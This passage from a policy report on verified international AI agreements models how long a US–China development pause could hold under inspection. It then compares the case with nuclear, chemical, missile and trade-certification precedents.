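|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Catch-up time falls below the critical 6.89 months at month 18.9. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both governments would rather race than pay for the necessary checks. A treaty would also fail if it fixed its inspection standard at the outset. A ten-month limit for detecting a breach, for example, would be short enough on the first day but too long a year later, when the follower needs only 8.61 months to catch up.

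The example assumes that compute grows somewhat faster than it has recently. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, doubling about every seven and a half months. At that rate, with the same 12 months to respond at the start, the pause in the example would last until roughly month 23. Growth may be slowing further, since Epoch AI finds that the capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

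An agreement could also limit the growth of compute. If neither country added chips, the follower's catch-up time would stop shrinking. Checks on chip factories would therefore be especially valuable, because they would preserve the time in which every other check is useful. But *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues for building more compute during a coordinated slowdown, so that developers can use safer but less efficient methods. The post calls the extra chips "dry tinder", because they would make a new race faster and more dangerous if the deal collapsed.

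The most questionable assumption is that the follower wins once it passes the leader's frozen models. If the follower started cheating on the first day and the leader kept to the pause for the full three years, the follower would pull ahead, but the leader would still reach the final milestone first, at month 39.6, because its research is much faster. Gan's dates therefore apply only if a temporary lead is enough to win, for example because a government could immediately use it to disable its rival's defences.

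### What would lengthen or shorten it

Changing the terms of the agreement, or the strength of the follower, moves the end of the pause by many months.

| Change to the example | Catch-up time at the start (months) | Catch-up time needed (months) | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 6.89 | 18.9 |
| Both do equal, verified safety research | 12.0 | 5.44 | 25.5 |
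| Monitoring costs half as much | 12.0 | 3.45 | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | 12.0 | 13.79 | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month | 12.0 | 7.89 | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 12.0 | 8.89 | 10.9 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | 4.4 | 6.89 | Never starts |

Matched safety research helps by making cooperation more valuable. In Gan's simulation, the follower normally learns about safety half as fast as the leader. Requiring it to match the leader cuts the risk of catastrophe in a three-year pause by about a third, from 2.3 to 1.6 percent. If the 10 percent risk in the payoff table falls by the same proportion, the value of cooperation rises from 2.5 to 2.6. Cheating is then less tempting, and both countries will pay for more inspections. The benefit disappears if verifying the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27 percent.

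If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation can hold at every date the model covers, which is the strongest argument in the example for investing in cheaper monitoring. The model applies only until month 31.8, because from then on the scheduled restart would come before a cheating state could catch up. If the cost doubles, the agreement can't start, so a modest error in estimating that cost could reverse the conclusion about whether a pause is possible.

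A penalty for cheating would also help the pause last, since the example has none beyond the return to an open race. If other countries' sanctions cost a government caught cheating another 0.5, it would be left with 0.5 instead of 1.0. Inspectors would then need only a 26 percent chance of catching a breach in time, and the pause could last about as long as it does with matched safety research. On the other hand, if control of AI were worth 8 to each government instead of 4, the critical window would rise to 8.9 months and the pause would end around month 11.

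The agreement is much weaker when the two powers have equal compute. A follower with as much compute as the leader doesn't need diffusion to catch up and closes a six-month gap in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Halving the cost of monitoring would allow a pause to start, but by Gan's formula the pause would hold for only about five months.

If the countries also had equally capable models, any secret advance would immediately put the country that cheated ahead. How long they could cooperate would then depend on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation could last until month 12.4 if a country needed a 12-month lead, but it could not begin if six months were enough.

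China seems to be far from equality with the leader, but closer to it than the follower in the example. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at 7 percent of that of the world's largest AI data centre. Two sites are weak evidence of national totals, but the count of frontier chips that Koopmanschap and Barten cite gives a similar share, attributing 1.12 million of 20.2 million to China. A follower with 7 percent of the leader's compute, used equally well, would do its own research at about 27 percent of the leader's pace, twice the speed that Gan assumes. With the same six-month gap, it would need 9.1 months to catch up at the start of the pause, and the pause would hold only until month 8.

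### Checking the rules or building them into chips

The example assumes that inspectors can report a breach but cannot prevent it. In *Part III* of a study of "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", Aarne and Petrie (2025) compare this approach with rules that AI chips enforce themselves. They propose attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip. Under a verification-only agreement, the processor would report what the chip had done. Under a ruleset agreement, it would block forbidden work, such as a very large training run without the required safety tests, and the participating states would have to approve any change to the rules.

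Their model is simpler than Gan's. Cooperation is worth 1 to each state and winning a race is worth *U*, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. A race ends in catastrophe with probability *p*. If there is no catastrophe, the state that broke the agreement first wins with probability *q*. Cheating does not pay as long as

*U*(1 − *p*)*q* < 1.

Aarne and Petrie take 1.5 for *U* and 10 percent for *p*. The agreement is then stable if the first side to cheat would have less than a 74 percent chance of winning. To arrive at 10 percent, they start from a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, in which the median estimate of the risk of outcomes as bad as human extinction was 5 percent or more. They then allow for the extra danger of an uncoordinated race.

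The value of winning is harder to estimate. A state that valued territory and resources in proportion to their amount might value winning 2 to 10 times as much as cooperation. If winning is worth twice as much, the limit on the cheat's chances falls from 74 to 56 percent, and raising it back to three quarters requires a catastrophe risk of about 33 percent. The inequality also implies that cheating is never worthwhile if *p* is above 1 − 1/*U*, which is one third when *U* is 1.5. The study gives this threshold as 1/*U*, which does not follow from its own condition.

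Aarne and Petrie judge that verification alone would probably be more stable than rules built into chips. Under verification, the victim of a breach can redirect all its chips as soon as it learns of the breach, which keeps the cheater's chance of winning close to 50 percent. With built-in rules, a state that secretly found a way around them could race while its rival's chips were still restricted. Gan's table suggests that if the victim needed two months to unlock its own chips, the pause would end at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

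This comparison leaves out an advantage of built-in rules. If they work, they can stop a state from cheating, or at least slow it down by forcing it to tamper with chips one at a time. They also prevent the sudden collapse that could follow a breach of a verification-only agreement, when both sides could turn all their chips to dangerous work within days. Aarne and Petrie would prefer built-in rules if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive victory, but they do not find such a quick victory plausible at present. Much depends on whether the processors have a software flaw that would let a state unlock thousands of chips at once.

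In Aarne and Petrie's model, a greater risk of catastrophe always makes an agreement more stable, but in Gan's the risk can be so great that retaliation is no longer credible. Under the scenario's own estimates, a race starting immediately carries an 80 percent risk of catastrophe. A leader that discovered a breach would then rather lose its position than join the race, and since the follower knows this, no amount of monitoring deters it from breaching the agreement. The threat to retaliate becomes credible only after 6.1 months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and cooperation can then last until month 10.4.

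The difference comes from how each model treats defeat. Aarne and Petrie count defeat as no better than catastrophe, so a state loses nothing by retaliating. They admit this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. Governments that believed the most serious warnings would therefore need a response less dangerous than a full race, such as sanctions or sabotage of the secret project.

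### Bargaining between leader and follower

The leader can pause alone for about a year before the follower catches up. In Gan's simulation, this cuts the risk of catastrophe from 80 to 29 percent, compared with 27 percent for a 12-month pause by both countries. An agreement helps mainly after the first year, because a joint pause can continue without the leader losing its position. A 24-month joint pause cuts the risk to 7 percent, assuming that whoever finishes first also makes the other country's AI safe. If the follower instead completes its own programme, with its own dangers, the risk is 79 percent, and the leader has much more reason to care how the follower does its safety research.

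The leader can also gain time by slowing the follower. Cutting the speed of the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip restrictions might, would lengthen its catch-up time from 12 to 13.5 months. Halving the rate at which the follower learns from the leader would lengthen it to 14.9 months. Better security at the leader's laboratories might therefore support a pause more than tighter export controls would, though the model ignores the cost of either.

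A stronger leader can get a less durable agreement. If the leader expects to win 55 percent of the control in an open race instead of half, the follower gains less from cooperation and is more tempted to break out, so the pause ends at month 10.8. At 60 percent it ends at month 2.9, and at 45 percent it lasts until month 25.7.

Concessions could offset this effect. Gan does not include side payments, but they are simple to add. Suppose that in the 55 percent case the leader gave the follower something worth 0.2 on condition that both complied to the end. The pause could then last until month 18.9 again, and the leader would still do better than in a race until then. The payment might be chips, access to models or a share of AI profits, as long as the follower would lose it by cheating.

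Aarne and Petrie expect concessions to go the other way, from the follower to the leader. They assume a roughly equal settlement, which requires the leader to give up its advantage. A leader with an 80 percent chance of winning a race would refuse such an agreement unless it estimated the risk of catastrophe at more than 17 percent, so the follower might have to offer it better terms. In Gan's example, each country keeps under cooperation the share of control it would have won in a race, and the follower needs persuading instead.

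## Historical cases: what inspected agreements did to rivalry and trade

Governments have let foreign inspectors into reactors, missile factories and chemical plants for decades. Nuclear energy is the closest match to AI, because in both fields the same equipment serves civilian and military purposes and a few suppliers sell it to many buyers.

### Nuclear safeguards as a condition of sale

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, runs checks called safeguards, meant to show that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Each facility lists its material by type, quantity and location. Inspectors measure some of it, seal containers and leave cameras running between visits. The agency then compares the state's declarations with its own measurements and with outside information such as news reports and trade data (Krawec, *Mapping IAEA Verification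 Tools to International AI Governance*, 2026). A state would have to make all of these agree to hide a diversion.

Nuclear safeguards are cheap compared with military spending. In 2023 the IAEA employed 848 safeguards staff, who carried out 3,136 verifications in the field and spent about €190 million. They were responsible for 1,367 sites holding nearly 236,000 "significant quantities" of nuclear material, each roughly enough for one bomb. The IAEA therefore spent about €800 per significant quantity that year, not counting what the checks cost site operators.

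Suppliers gradually made safeguards a condition of trade. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to agree on common rules. From 1978 the United States would sell only to countries that accepted safeguards on all their nuclear facilities, including those built without American help. The group adopted the same rule in 1992.

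Buyers had good reason to comply, because most power reactors run on fuel that few countries make. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) counts 31 countries with working nuclear energy programmes but only 12 that produce fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Eleven of those 12 belong to the Suppliers Group. In the 1970s the United States also used its influence over other exporters to block or restrict sales of the most sensitive equipment to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

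The amount of trade that safeguards created is harder to estimate. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann analysed more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 and found that suppliers mostly acted for strategic reasons, such as strengthening friendly countries. He found very little sign that concern about proliferation guided their choices. Safeguards probably made many sales easier for suppliers to defend at home, but suppliers chose their buyers largely for political reasons.

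### Whether civilian aid spread the bomb

Nuclear trade under safeguards may have contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann 2009) used the same agreements and found that countries receiving civilian nuclear help were more likely to start weapons programmes and to succeed in building a bomb, especially if they also faced a military threat. Even training scientists or supplying a research reactor raised the risk.

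Miller reaches a more reassuring conclusion by looking only at countries that were building or operating power reactors. The table shows how often countries began to pursue nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2000. The last column is Miller's rates multiplied by the number of observations, each covering one country in one year.

| Country's power reactors | Observations | Yearly chance of starting a weapons programme | Approximate number of starts |
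|---|---|---|---|
| None operating | 5,606 | 0.25% | 14 |
| At least one operating | 592 | 0.17% | 1 |
| None operating or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% | 11 |
| At least one operating or under construction | 780 | 0.51% | 4 |

Whether a nuclear energy programme makes a state more likely to seek weapons depends on how the programme is defined. If reactors under construction count, a programme more than doubles the risk, but that result depends on about four cases. One is Iran, where work on the reactor had stopped by the time the weapons programme began. After Miller controls for wealth and industrial capacity, an energy programme raises the estimated odds of seeking weapons by 40 percent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from no effect. Industrial capacity multiplies the odds by seven.

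The two findings are less contradictory than they look. The agreements Fuhrmann studied cover many kinds of help, and more than 20 of the countries that signed agreements on nuclear power never started building a power reactor. Those countries could gain knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign fuel. A country with a working nuclear power industry, by contrast, draws attention from inspectors and spies, and sanctions could cut off its electricity. Miller argues that these political restraints offset the technical help. If so, exports that keep the buyer dependent on the supplier are safer than those that teach the buyer to manage alone.

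Both studies have trouble separating cause from effect. A government may ask for civilian nuclear help because it already wants a bomb.

### States that sign what they already mean to keep

The same difficulty affects estimates of what the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 members, most of which promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards. Countries with no interest in the bomb lose little by joining, so membership would look effective even if it changed nobody's behaviour.

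CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* divides the treaty's members into three types. Some never wanted nuclear weapons. Others did, but joined under pressure from allies or to obtain civilian technology, and then found that inspections and the threat of sanctions made a weapons programme too risky. A third type joined under one government and regretted it under the next. The treaty restrains only the second and third types, but all three have reason to claim that they never wanted nuclear weapons.

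Of 13 statistical studies of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, six found that it was associated with less proliferation, and seven found mixed results or no clear effect. The treaty's effect is hard to isolate because countries that don't want nuclear weapons may be more likely to join. The most careful attempt to deal with this problem, by Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu in 2016, estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, then compared members with non-members that had looked equally likely to join. The yearly chance of pursuing nuclear weapons was 6.65 percent for non-members and 1.14 percent for members.

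A hidden factor would have to be large to reverse a sixfold difference. But governments take great care to conceal the most important such factor, which is how much they want the bomb. The treaty probably did restrain some states, but nobody can reliably measure how much.

### What safeguards did not prevent

CSIS's *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* notes that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its safeguards. North Korea came close. It joined the treaty in 1985 but did not tell the IAEA about its reactors until 1992, by which time it had probably made enough plutonium for one or two bombs. It left in 2003 and tested a weapon three years later.

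Iraq was a member too. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began enriching uranium in secret, and it was probably only a few years from a crude bomb when the 1991 Gulf War ended the programme. Miller describes how American intelligence focused on reactors instead. A 1983 CIA report found no identifiable weapons programme and judged that Iraq would need a foreign reactor, preferably a power reactor, to get a bomb by the 1990s.

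These failures led the IAEA to draw up a voluntary Additional Protocol in 1997, giving inspectors more information and access to more places. By the end of 2024, according to the IAEA, 137 of the 182 states with comprehensive safeguards had accepted it. The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in only 75 of them. For most other states, it could vouch only for the material they had declared. After more than half a century of practice, nuclear inspectors still find it much easier to check declared activity than to rule out undeclared activity, the same problem that Baker and colleagues describe for AI.

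Iran shows that inspectors can lose access when detection leads to war instead of a settlement. The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. According to the IAEA (2026), Iran told the agency in February 2026 that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". A second war began on 28 February, and the Institute for Science and International Security (2026) notes that the agency carried out no safeguards checks in Iran after that date. By June the agency could not say how much enriched uranium Iran had or where it was, according to Dawn's *UN nuclear watchdog says it has been unable to inspect Iranian facilities* (2026).

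The attackers hit Iranian facilities that were under safeguards. Whether or not inspection reports helped them choose targets, a government thinking of opening its data centres will notice that inspections did not protect those facilities, while governments on the other side will remember that Iran had hidden nuclear work from inspectors before. The attacks were meant to stop Iran's nuclear programme, but they also left the outside world knowing much less about it.

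### A treaty with two classes of member

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Inspectors check only selected facilities in those countries, while other members must put all their nuclear material under safeguards. India has never joined the treaty, and CENJOWS (2026), an Indian defence institute, argues that this permanent distinction weakens the treaty's legitimacy.

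In exchange for their privilege, the five promised to pursue disarmament, and many other members think they have broken that promise. The treaty's review conference in May 2026 ended without agreement, as the conferences of 2015 and 2022 had. The immediate cause was a dispute between the United States and Iran over the final text's description of Iran's programme. But Flatoff and Kimball report in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) that the five nuclear powers, despite their quarrels with one another, worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments from the draft. In *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026), Chatham House also blames their resistance to serious talks. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu,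 warned the five that they were wrong to expect others to keep their side of the bargain if the five did not keep theirs.

Members have stayed in the treaty despite this complaint, and only North Korea has left. The main harm has been that the rules are harder to improve. Brazil, for example, said in its 2008 defence strategy that it would not accept additions to the treaty's restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament, and it stayed out of the Additional Protocol. An unequal agreement can last a long time if members would lose a lot by leaving, but its weaker members have little reason to accept tighter checks when the technology changes.

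### Missile treaties and trust

The United States and the Soviet Union used inspections to limit weapons that both already had. Their Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two sides had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors counted the missiles and watched their destruction. They could also make short-notice visits, up to 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. Each side could station up to 30 inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile plants. The Americans chose Votkinsk, in Russia, because the factory there made a permitted missile whose first stage looked much like that of a banned one.

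Harack and colleagues cite the treaty as a case in which better ways of checking missiles allowed governments to agree to more. Politics had also changed by then. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in 1985 wanting to cut the cost of the arms race, and in 1986 the Soviet Union accepted inspections of military exercises in Europe. When it then agreed to intrusive checks on missiles, the United States dropped its demand for inspections anywhere at any time, partly because it did not want Soviet inspectors in American defence companies' plants. Some trust therefore existed before the treaty, and the inspections made it safer for each government to act on that trust.

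The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), signed in 1991, applied similar methods to long-range nuclear weapons. Its successor, New START, capped the United States and Russia at 1,550 deployed warheads each and allowed each country 18 inspections a year. They had carried out 328 by March 2020, when the pandemic interrupted the visits. Inspections had continued after Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, when relations were very poor. Nine years of inspections gave both militaries reliable numbers for planning, even while their governments were imposing sanctions on each other, but did not make the two countries friendly.

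Inspections could not save either treaty once a government no longer wanted it. INF inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty specified. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, and the United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Without inspections, the two sides had only intelligence and accusations, though nobody can know whether continued inspections would have deterred a violation or settled the dispute. Russia refused to let New START inspections resume in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine. Pugwash (2026), an organisation of scientists that works on disarmament, lists New START's expiry in February 2026 as the latest in a series of losses that began when the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty ended in 2002.

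The nuclear material in warheads, unlike the missiles that carried them, had a civilian market. Under a 1993 agreement, Russia diluted 500 tonnes of highly enriched uranium from its weapons programme and sold it to the United States as reactor fuel. American monitors visited the Russian plants to confirm where the uranium came from. For much of the next 20 years, this fuel generated around a tenth of American electricity. This is the clearest case in this section of verified trade between former enemies, but it depended on Russia having a large surplus of uranium and badly needing the money.

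### Why chemical companies accepted inspectors and drug companies did not

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1997 brought inspectors into private industry. It sorts dangerous chemicals into three schedules according to their military and commercial uses. Companies declare what they make, and inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons visit some of their plants. In a typical recent year they made 241 industrial inspections among roughly 5,000 eligible sites, a rate at which plants were inspected about once every 20 years on average. The organisation's total annual budget is about €70 to €80 million. By 2023 its inspectors had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons.

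The convention also penalises states that stay out. Members may not sell them chemicals in the first two schedules, and may sell those in the third only with a guarantee about their use. American chemical companies had helped to design the inspections and lobbied the Senate to ratify the convention, warning that staying out could cost them some $600 million a year in exports. The restrictions gave firms that had nothing to do with weapons a commercial reason to want inspections. Membership grew from 87 states at the start to 193.

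As with the nuclear treaty, many of those states had no weapons to give up. The convention worked less well on governments that wanted to keep their chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of an American attack and surrendered about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators later held its air force responsible for further gas attacks. Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017, and the following year Britain accused Russian military intelligence of using a nerve agent in Salisbury. Members can demand an immediate inspection of any suspicious site, but in the convention's first 25 years none did, perhaps because a search that found nothing would embarrass the accuser.

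The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. Members negotiated a verification protocol from 1995 to 2001. The United States rejected the result, arguing that the inspections would not catch a determined cheat but would expose its biodefence work and its companies' trade secrets. American drug companies had raised the same objection, fearing that a visitor could learn a valuable process from a glance at the equipment or a sample of the microbes. Members have an annual information exchange as a confidence-building measure, but only about half of them usually take part.

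Chemical companies had trade secrets too, so secrecy alone does not explain why drug companies opposed inspection. Inspectors at chemical plants could learn a good deal by comparing tonnes of raw material with tonnes of product. Such accounting is almost useless in biology, because a culture can be regrown from a single vial within days, and the same fermenter can produce a vaccine or a weapon. Drug companies were therefore asked to risk their secrets for checks that would prove little. AI inspections would face similar opposition if companies had to reveal their models but inspectors could not show that the companies had no other copies.

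### Coal, steel and shared control

In 1951 France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community to manage the two materials jointly. Heavy industry and arms production both depended on coal and steel, and France feared a revived Germany that controlled the Ruhr coalfield. The six countries removed tariffs and quotas on the two products and gave a common High Authority power to collect information from companies, check their records and fine them. A levy of less than 1 percent on the value of coal and steel output funded the Community.

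Through the European Coal and Steel Community, West Germany escaped the controls the wartime Allies had placed on the Ruhr, and France gained secure access to German coal. Harack and colleagues cite the Community as a rare case of states pooling resources central to their security and prosperity. Because French and German officials ran the same institution, each government could see much of what the other's industry was doing without sending inspectors to look for violations.

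The economic gains are harder to find than the political ones. Steel production and trade grew quickly in the 1950s, but so did most of the Western European economy. The economists Barry Eichengreen and Andrea Boltho estimated in 2008 that European incomes would have been about 5 percent lower without European integration. That figure includes the effects of the customs union, the single market and much else, so the direct effect of a pool covering two products must have been far smaller. The pool probably contributed more by giving governments a working model for the European Economic Community, which the same six countries founded in 1957.

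Even the political effect has other possible causes. American troops guaranteed the security of all six countries, which also shared a fear of the Soviet Union. The High Authority was weak when members' interests diverged. In 1959, with unsold coal piling up, it asked for emergency powers over production and imports, and the member governments refused. A joint AI laboratory or chip pool between the United States and China would begin with no common protector or enemy and a much weaker habit of cooperation.

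### What nuclear accidents cost the rest of the industry

None of these treaties protected the nuclear industry from accidents, and the consequences of those accidents suggest how valuable public assurance can be. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but regulators imposed new requirements on every American plant, which added years and large costs to the plants under construction. After the far worse explosion at Chernobyl in 1986, Italian voters turned against nuclear power in a referendum, and by 1990 Italy had closed all its reactors, although none was of the Soviet design that had failed.

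The accidents explain only part of the industry's decline. American utilities had started cancelling reactors before 1979, as electricity demand slowed and construction costs rose, and they eventually cancelled every one they ordered between 1974 and 1978. Italy and Germany are better evidence of the accidents' effect, because they gave up plants that were already built. Germany shut eight reactors soon after the Fukushima accident in Japan in 2011 and closed the last of the others in 2023.

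Nuclear companies recognised that one bad operator could ruin all of them. Within a year of the Three Mile Island accident, American utilities set up an institute to inspect one another's plants, and operators formed a worldwide equivalent after Chernobyl. Governments were more cautious, and their 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety relies on national reports and peer review, without compulsory international inspections.

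AI companies face the same risk, since a disaster caused by one company's model could bring restrictions on all of them. Nuclear safeguards are designed to detect diverted material, and would not have revealed the faulty valve at Three Mile Island or the flawed reactor at Chernobyl. An AI treaty that checked only the size of training runs would likewise give the public little assurance about the products companies sell. For the treaty to bring the economic benefit of trust, inspectors would have to check for the failures that customers and voters fear.

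### What carries over to AI

Nuclear trade is the most encouraging precedent for AI because a few suppliers can set the terms in both industries. Harack and colleagues judge that deals to share chips or know-how could be about as verifiable as earlier deals on civilian nuclear energy. Scher and Thiergart propose monitoring the supply chain and tracking each chip from the factory, because they expect covert data centres to be harder to find. A supplier could sell chips only to buyers that accepted inspection of all their large data centres, much as the United States did with reactors from 1978.

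However, chips would give their supplier less leverage than nuclear fuel does. A typical power reactor needs new fuel every year or two, while an AI chip will run for years without help from its maker. A buyer that expelled inspectors would fall behind gradually as its chips aged, but could use them for forbidden work in the meantime. If chips needed regularly renewed licences to keep working, the supplier would regain that leverage and again be tempted to abuse it.

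Software is the part of AI that least fits the nuclear precedent. Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a site leaves a shortfall there, but a thief can copy an AI model and leave the original in place. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest keeping models inside heavily secured, closely monitored data centres, which would require security good enough to stop a state's spies. These measures would not help with models that developers had already published. In this respect AI resembles biology more than chemistry or uranium.

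The chemical industry shows that private companies can be inspected, but private ownership affects which inspections are practical. Krawec compared 24 of the IAEA's tools with possible AI equivalents. A public database of open information about AI seemed the easiest to create, since it needs nobody's permission. Voluntary company reports came next, though they depend on goodwill. A full inventory of the hardware in each data centre, the closest equivalent to nuclear accounting, seemed least feasible because it needs a central body with the power to demand it. The tools that are easiest to introduce are therefore also the easiest for a cheat to evade. Chemical inspectors have more power because every member of the Chemical Weapons Convention must pass laws compelling its companies to cooperate.

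AI also changes much faster than these institutions have adapted. The IAEA took six years after the Gulf War to write stronger rules, and in 2024 a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards still had not accepted them. An AI treaty would have to tighten its checks much sooner, as Gan's example showed. It would need a way to do so without a new round of ratification, and the weaker members would have to trust whoever could raise the standards.

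That trust would be hard to win if the regime divided states into those allowed to have frontier AI and those that were not. Scher and Thiergart point out that concentrating AI chips in a few countries, for example through export controls, makes verification easier because fewer governments have to take part. But it would also create that division. Countries without nuclear weapons could at least obtain most of the civilian benefits of nuclear energy. The civilian and military value of AI may be harder to separate, so the excluded countries would give up more.

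The high rate of compliance with the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties may overstate how well an AI agreement would work, because much of it comes from members that never wanted the weapons. An agreement between the United States and China would have no such members, because both want advanced AI. The American treaties with Moscow are a fairer comparison, since both sides had built the weapons they agreed to limit. But each side kept enough long-range missiles to destroy the other, so successful cheating could not have given either a decisive advantage. The United States and China would lack that protection during a pause in frontier AI development if they believed that a few months' lead could decide the contest.

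## Economic estimates: trade, finance and growth under verified rules

There is hardly any trade in verified AI to measure. But for decades outsiders have certified factories, approved countries' privacy laws, and published lists of governments with weak controls on money laundering or poor oversight of air safety. Economists have estimated how trade and investment changed afterwards. Their results suggest roughly how much trusted AI exporters might gain, and how much countries that cannot prove their compliance might lose. Agreements that limit AI development involve much larger sums, and the evidence on them is weaker.

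### Quality certificates and exports

ISO 9000 is a family of quality management standards published by the International Organization for Standardization. An independent auditor certifies that a firm follows documented procedures, and foreign buyers who can't inspect the factory rely on the certificate. Firms held nearly 777,000 certificates by 2005.

Potoski and Prakash (2009), in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers*, followed 140 countries from 1994 to 2004 and found that countries with more certificates exported more. The link was strongest for developing countries. One likely reason is that firms there have more trouble convincing foreign buyers of their quality, so buyers learn more from a certificate.

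Trade can also cause certification, since foreign customers often require it. In *International Standards and International Trade*, Clougherty and Grajek (2012) tried to separate this effect from the effect of certification on trade. They used a gravity model, which predicts trade between two countries from the size of their economies, the distance between them and other costs, for 91 countries in 1995, 2000 and 2005. To isolate the certification that trade had not caused, they used the spread of a related standard for environmental management. Both standards need the same national auditing system, but they argue that firms adopt the environmental one mainly because of domestic rules. Their estimate is biased if foreign buyers were demanding environmental certificates too.

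In the preferred estimate, a country that increases its certificates by 10 percent raises its exports by about 0.6 percent on average. But for about half of the 91 countries, exports tended to fall when trading partners certified more of their own firms, and all of these countries were developing or in transition from communism. If Australian firms obtained 10 percent more certificates, for example, British exports to Australia would rise by 1.0 percent and American exports by 0.4 percent, but Mexico's would fall by 0.3 percent and Guatemala's by 1.2 percent. Certification increased world trade overall, but it diverted some trade away from countries with few certificates.

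The two studies are compatible because a poor country's exports grow when its own firms get certificates and can shrink when only firms in the countries it sells to get them.

Of the 30 countries whose exports benefited most from certification abroad, 22 were European. The European Union (EU) had based much of its product-safety mark on ISO 9000, and each EU member had its own vote in the organisation that wrote the standard, while the United States had one. A government that helps write an AI standard could likewise favour tests that its own companies already pass.

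### Approved countries and digital trade

European privacy law is a closer parallel to AI, because customers can't see what a foreign company does with their data. Companies usually need special contracts to transfer personal data out of the EU. The European Commission can lift that requirement for a country with an "adequacy decision", which declares that the country protects personal data about as well as the EU does.

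*Digital Trade, Data Protection and the EU Adequacy Club* (Ferracane, Hoekman and colleagues, 2025) examines 14 EU adequacy decisions using trade data from 1995 to 2020. It compares trade in digital sectors, such as telecommunications, software and electronics, with other trade between the same countries in the same year. An adequacy decision raised a country's digital trade with the EU by 7 to 9 percent relative to its other trade. Countries with adequacy decisions also traded about 9 percent more with each other in these sectors, but only when one partner was the United States.

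This gain is useful but modest, roughly equal to one year of ordinary growth, since world exports of digitally delivered services grew by 8.1 percent a year from 2005 to 2022. The estimate is also sensitive to which trade is measured and which sectors are compared. When Ferracane and colleagues looked only at total digital trade, they found a significant effect for the American arrangements but none for the other countries. When they added business, financial and health services to the comparison between sectors, the effect on trade with the EU disappeared.

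Trade agreements with binding data protection clauses had a far stronger association with digital trade, about 39 percent by the same method. Some of that difference probably arises because governments are more likely to negotiate such agreements if they already expect a lot of digital trade.

Approval can also be withdrawn suddenly. The EU's highest court struck down the arrangement with the United States in 2015 because it did too little to limit American authorities' access to Europeans' data. The court struck down the replacement in 2020, when more than 5,300 companies had signed up. A company could follow every rule and still lose its approval because of what its government might do.

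AI verification might avoid part of this problem. If confidential computing kept a supplier from reading its customers' data, a court order could not make the supplier reveal that data, and a buyer would have less need to trust the supplier's government. The buyer would still have to trust the chip maker, which might answer to the same government.

### The cost of a failing grade

The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries created to fight money laundering and terrorist financing, publishes a "grey list" of countries that have serious weaknesses and have agreed to fix them. Foreign banks must spend more on checking customers from a listed country, and some close accounts instead, even though the list does not forbid any transaction.

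*The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) studied 89 mostly emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017. It used lasso, a machine-learning method that selects the relevant control variables from many candidates, and found that capital inflows fell by 7.6 percent of GDP on average when a country was on the gray list. Several earlier studies had found little or no effect.

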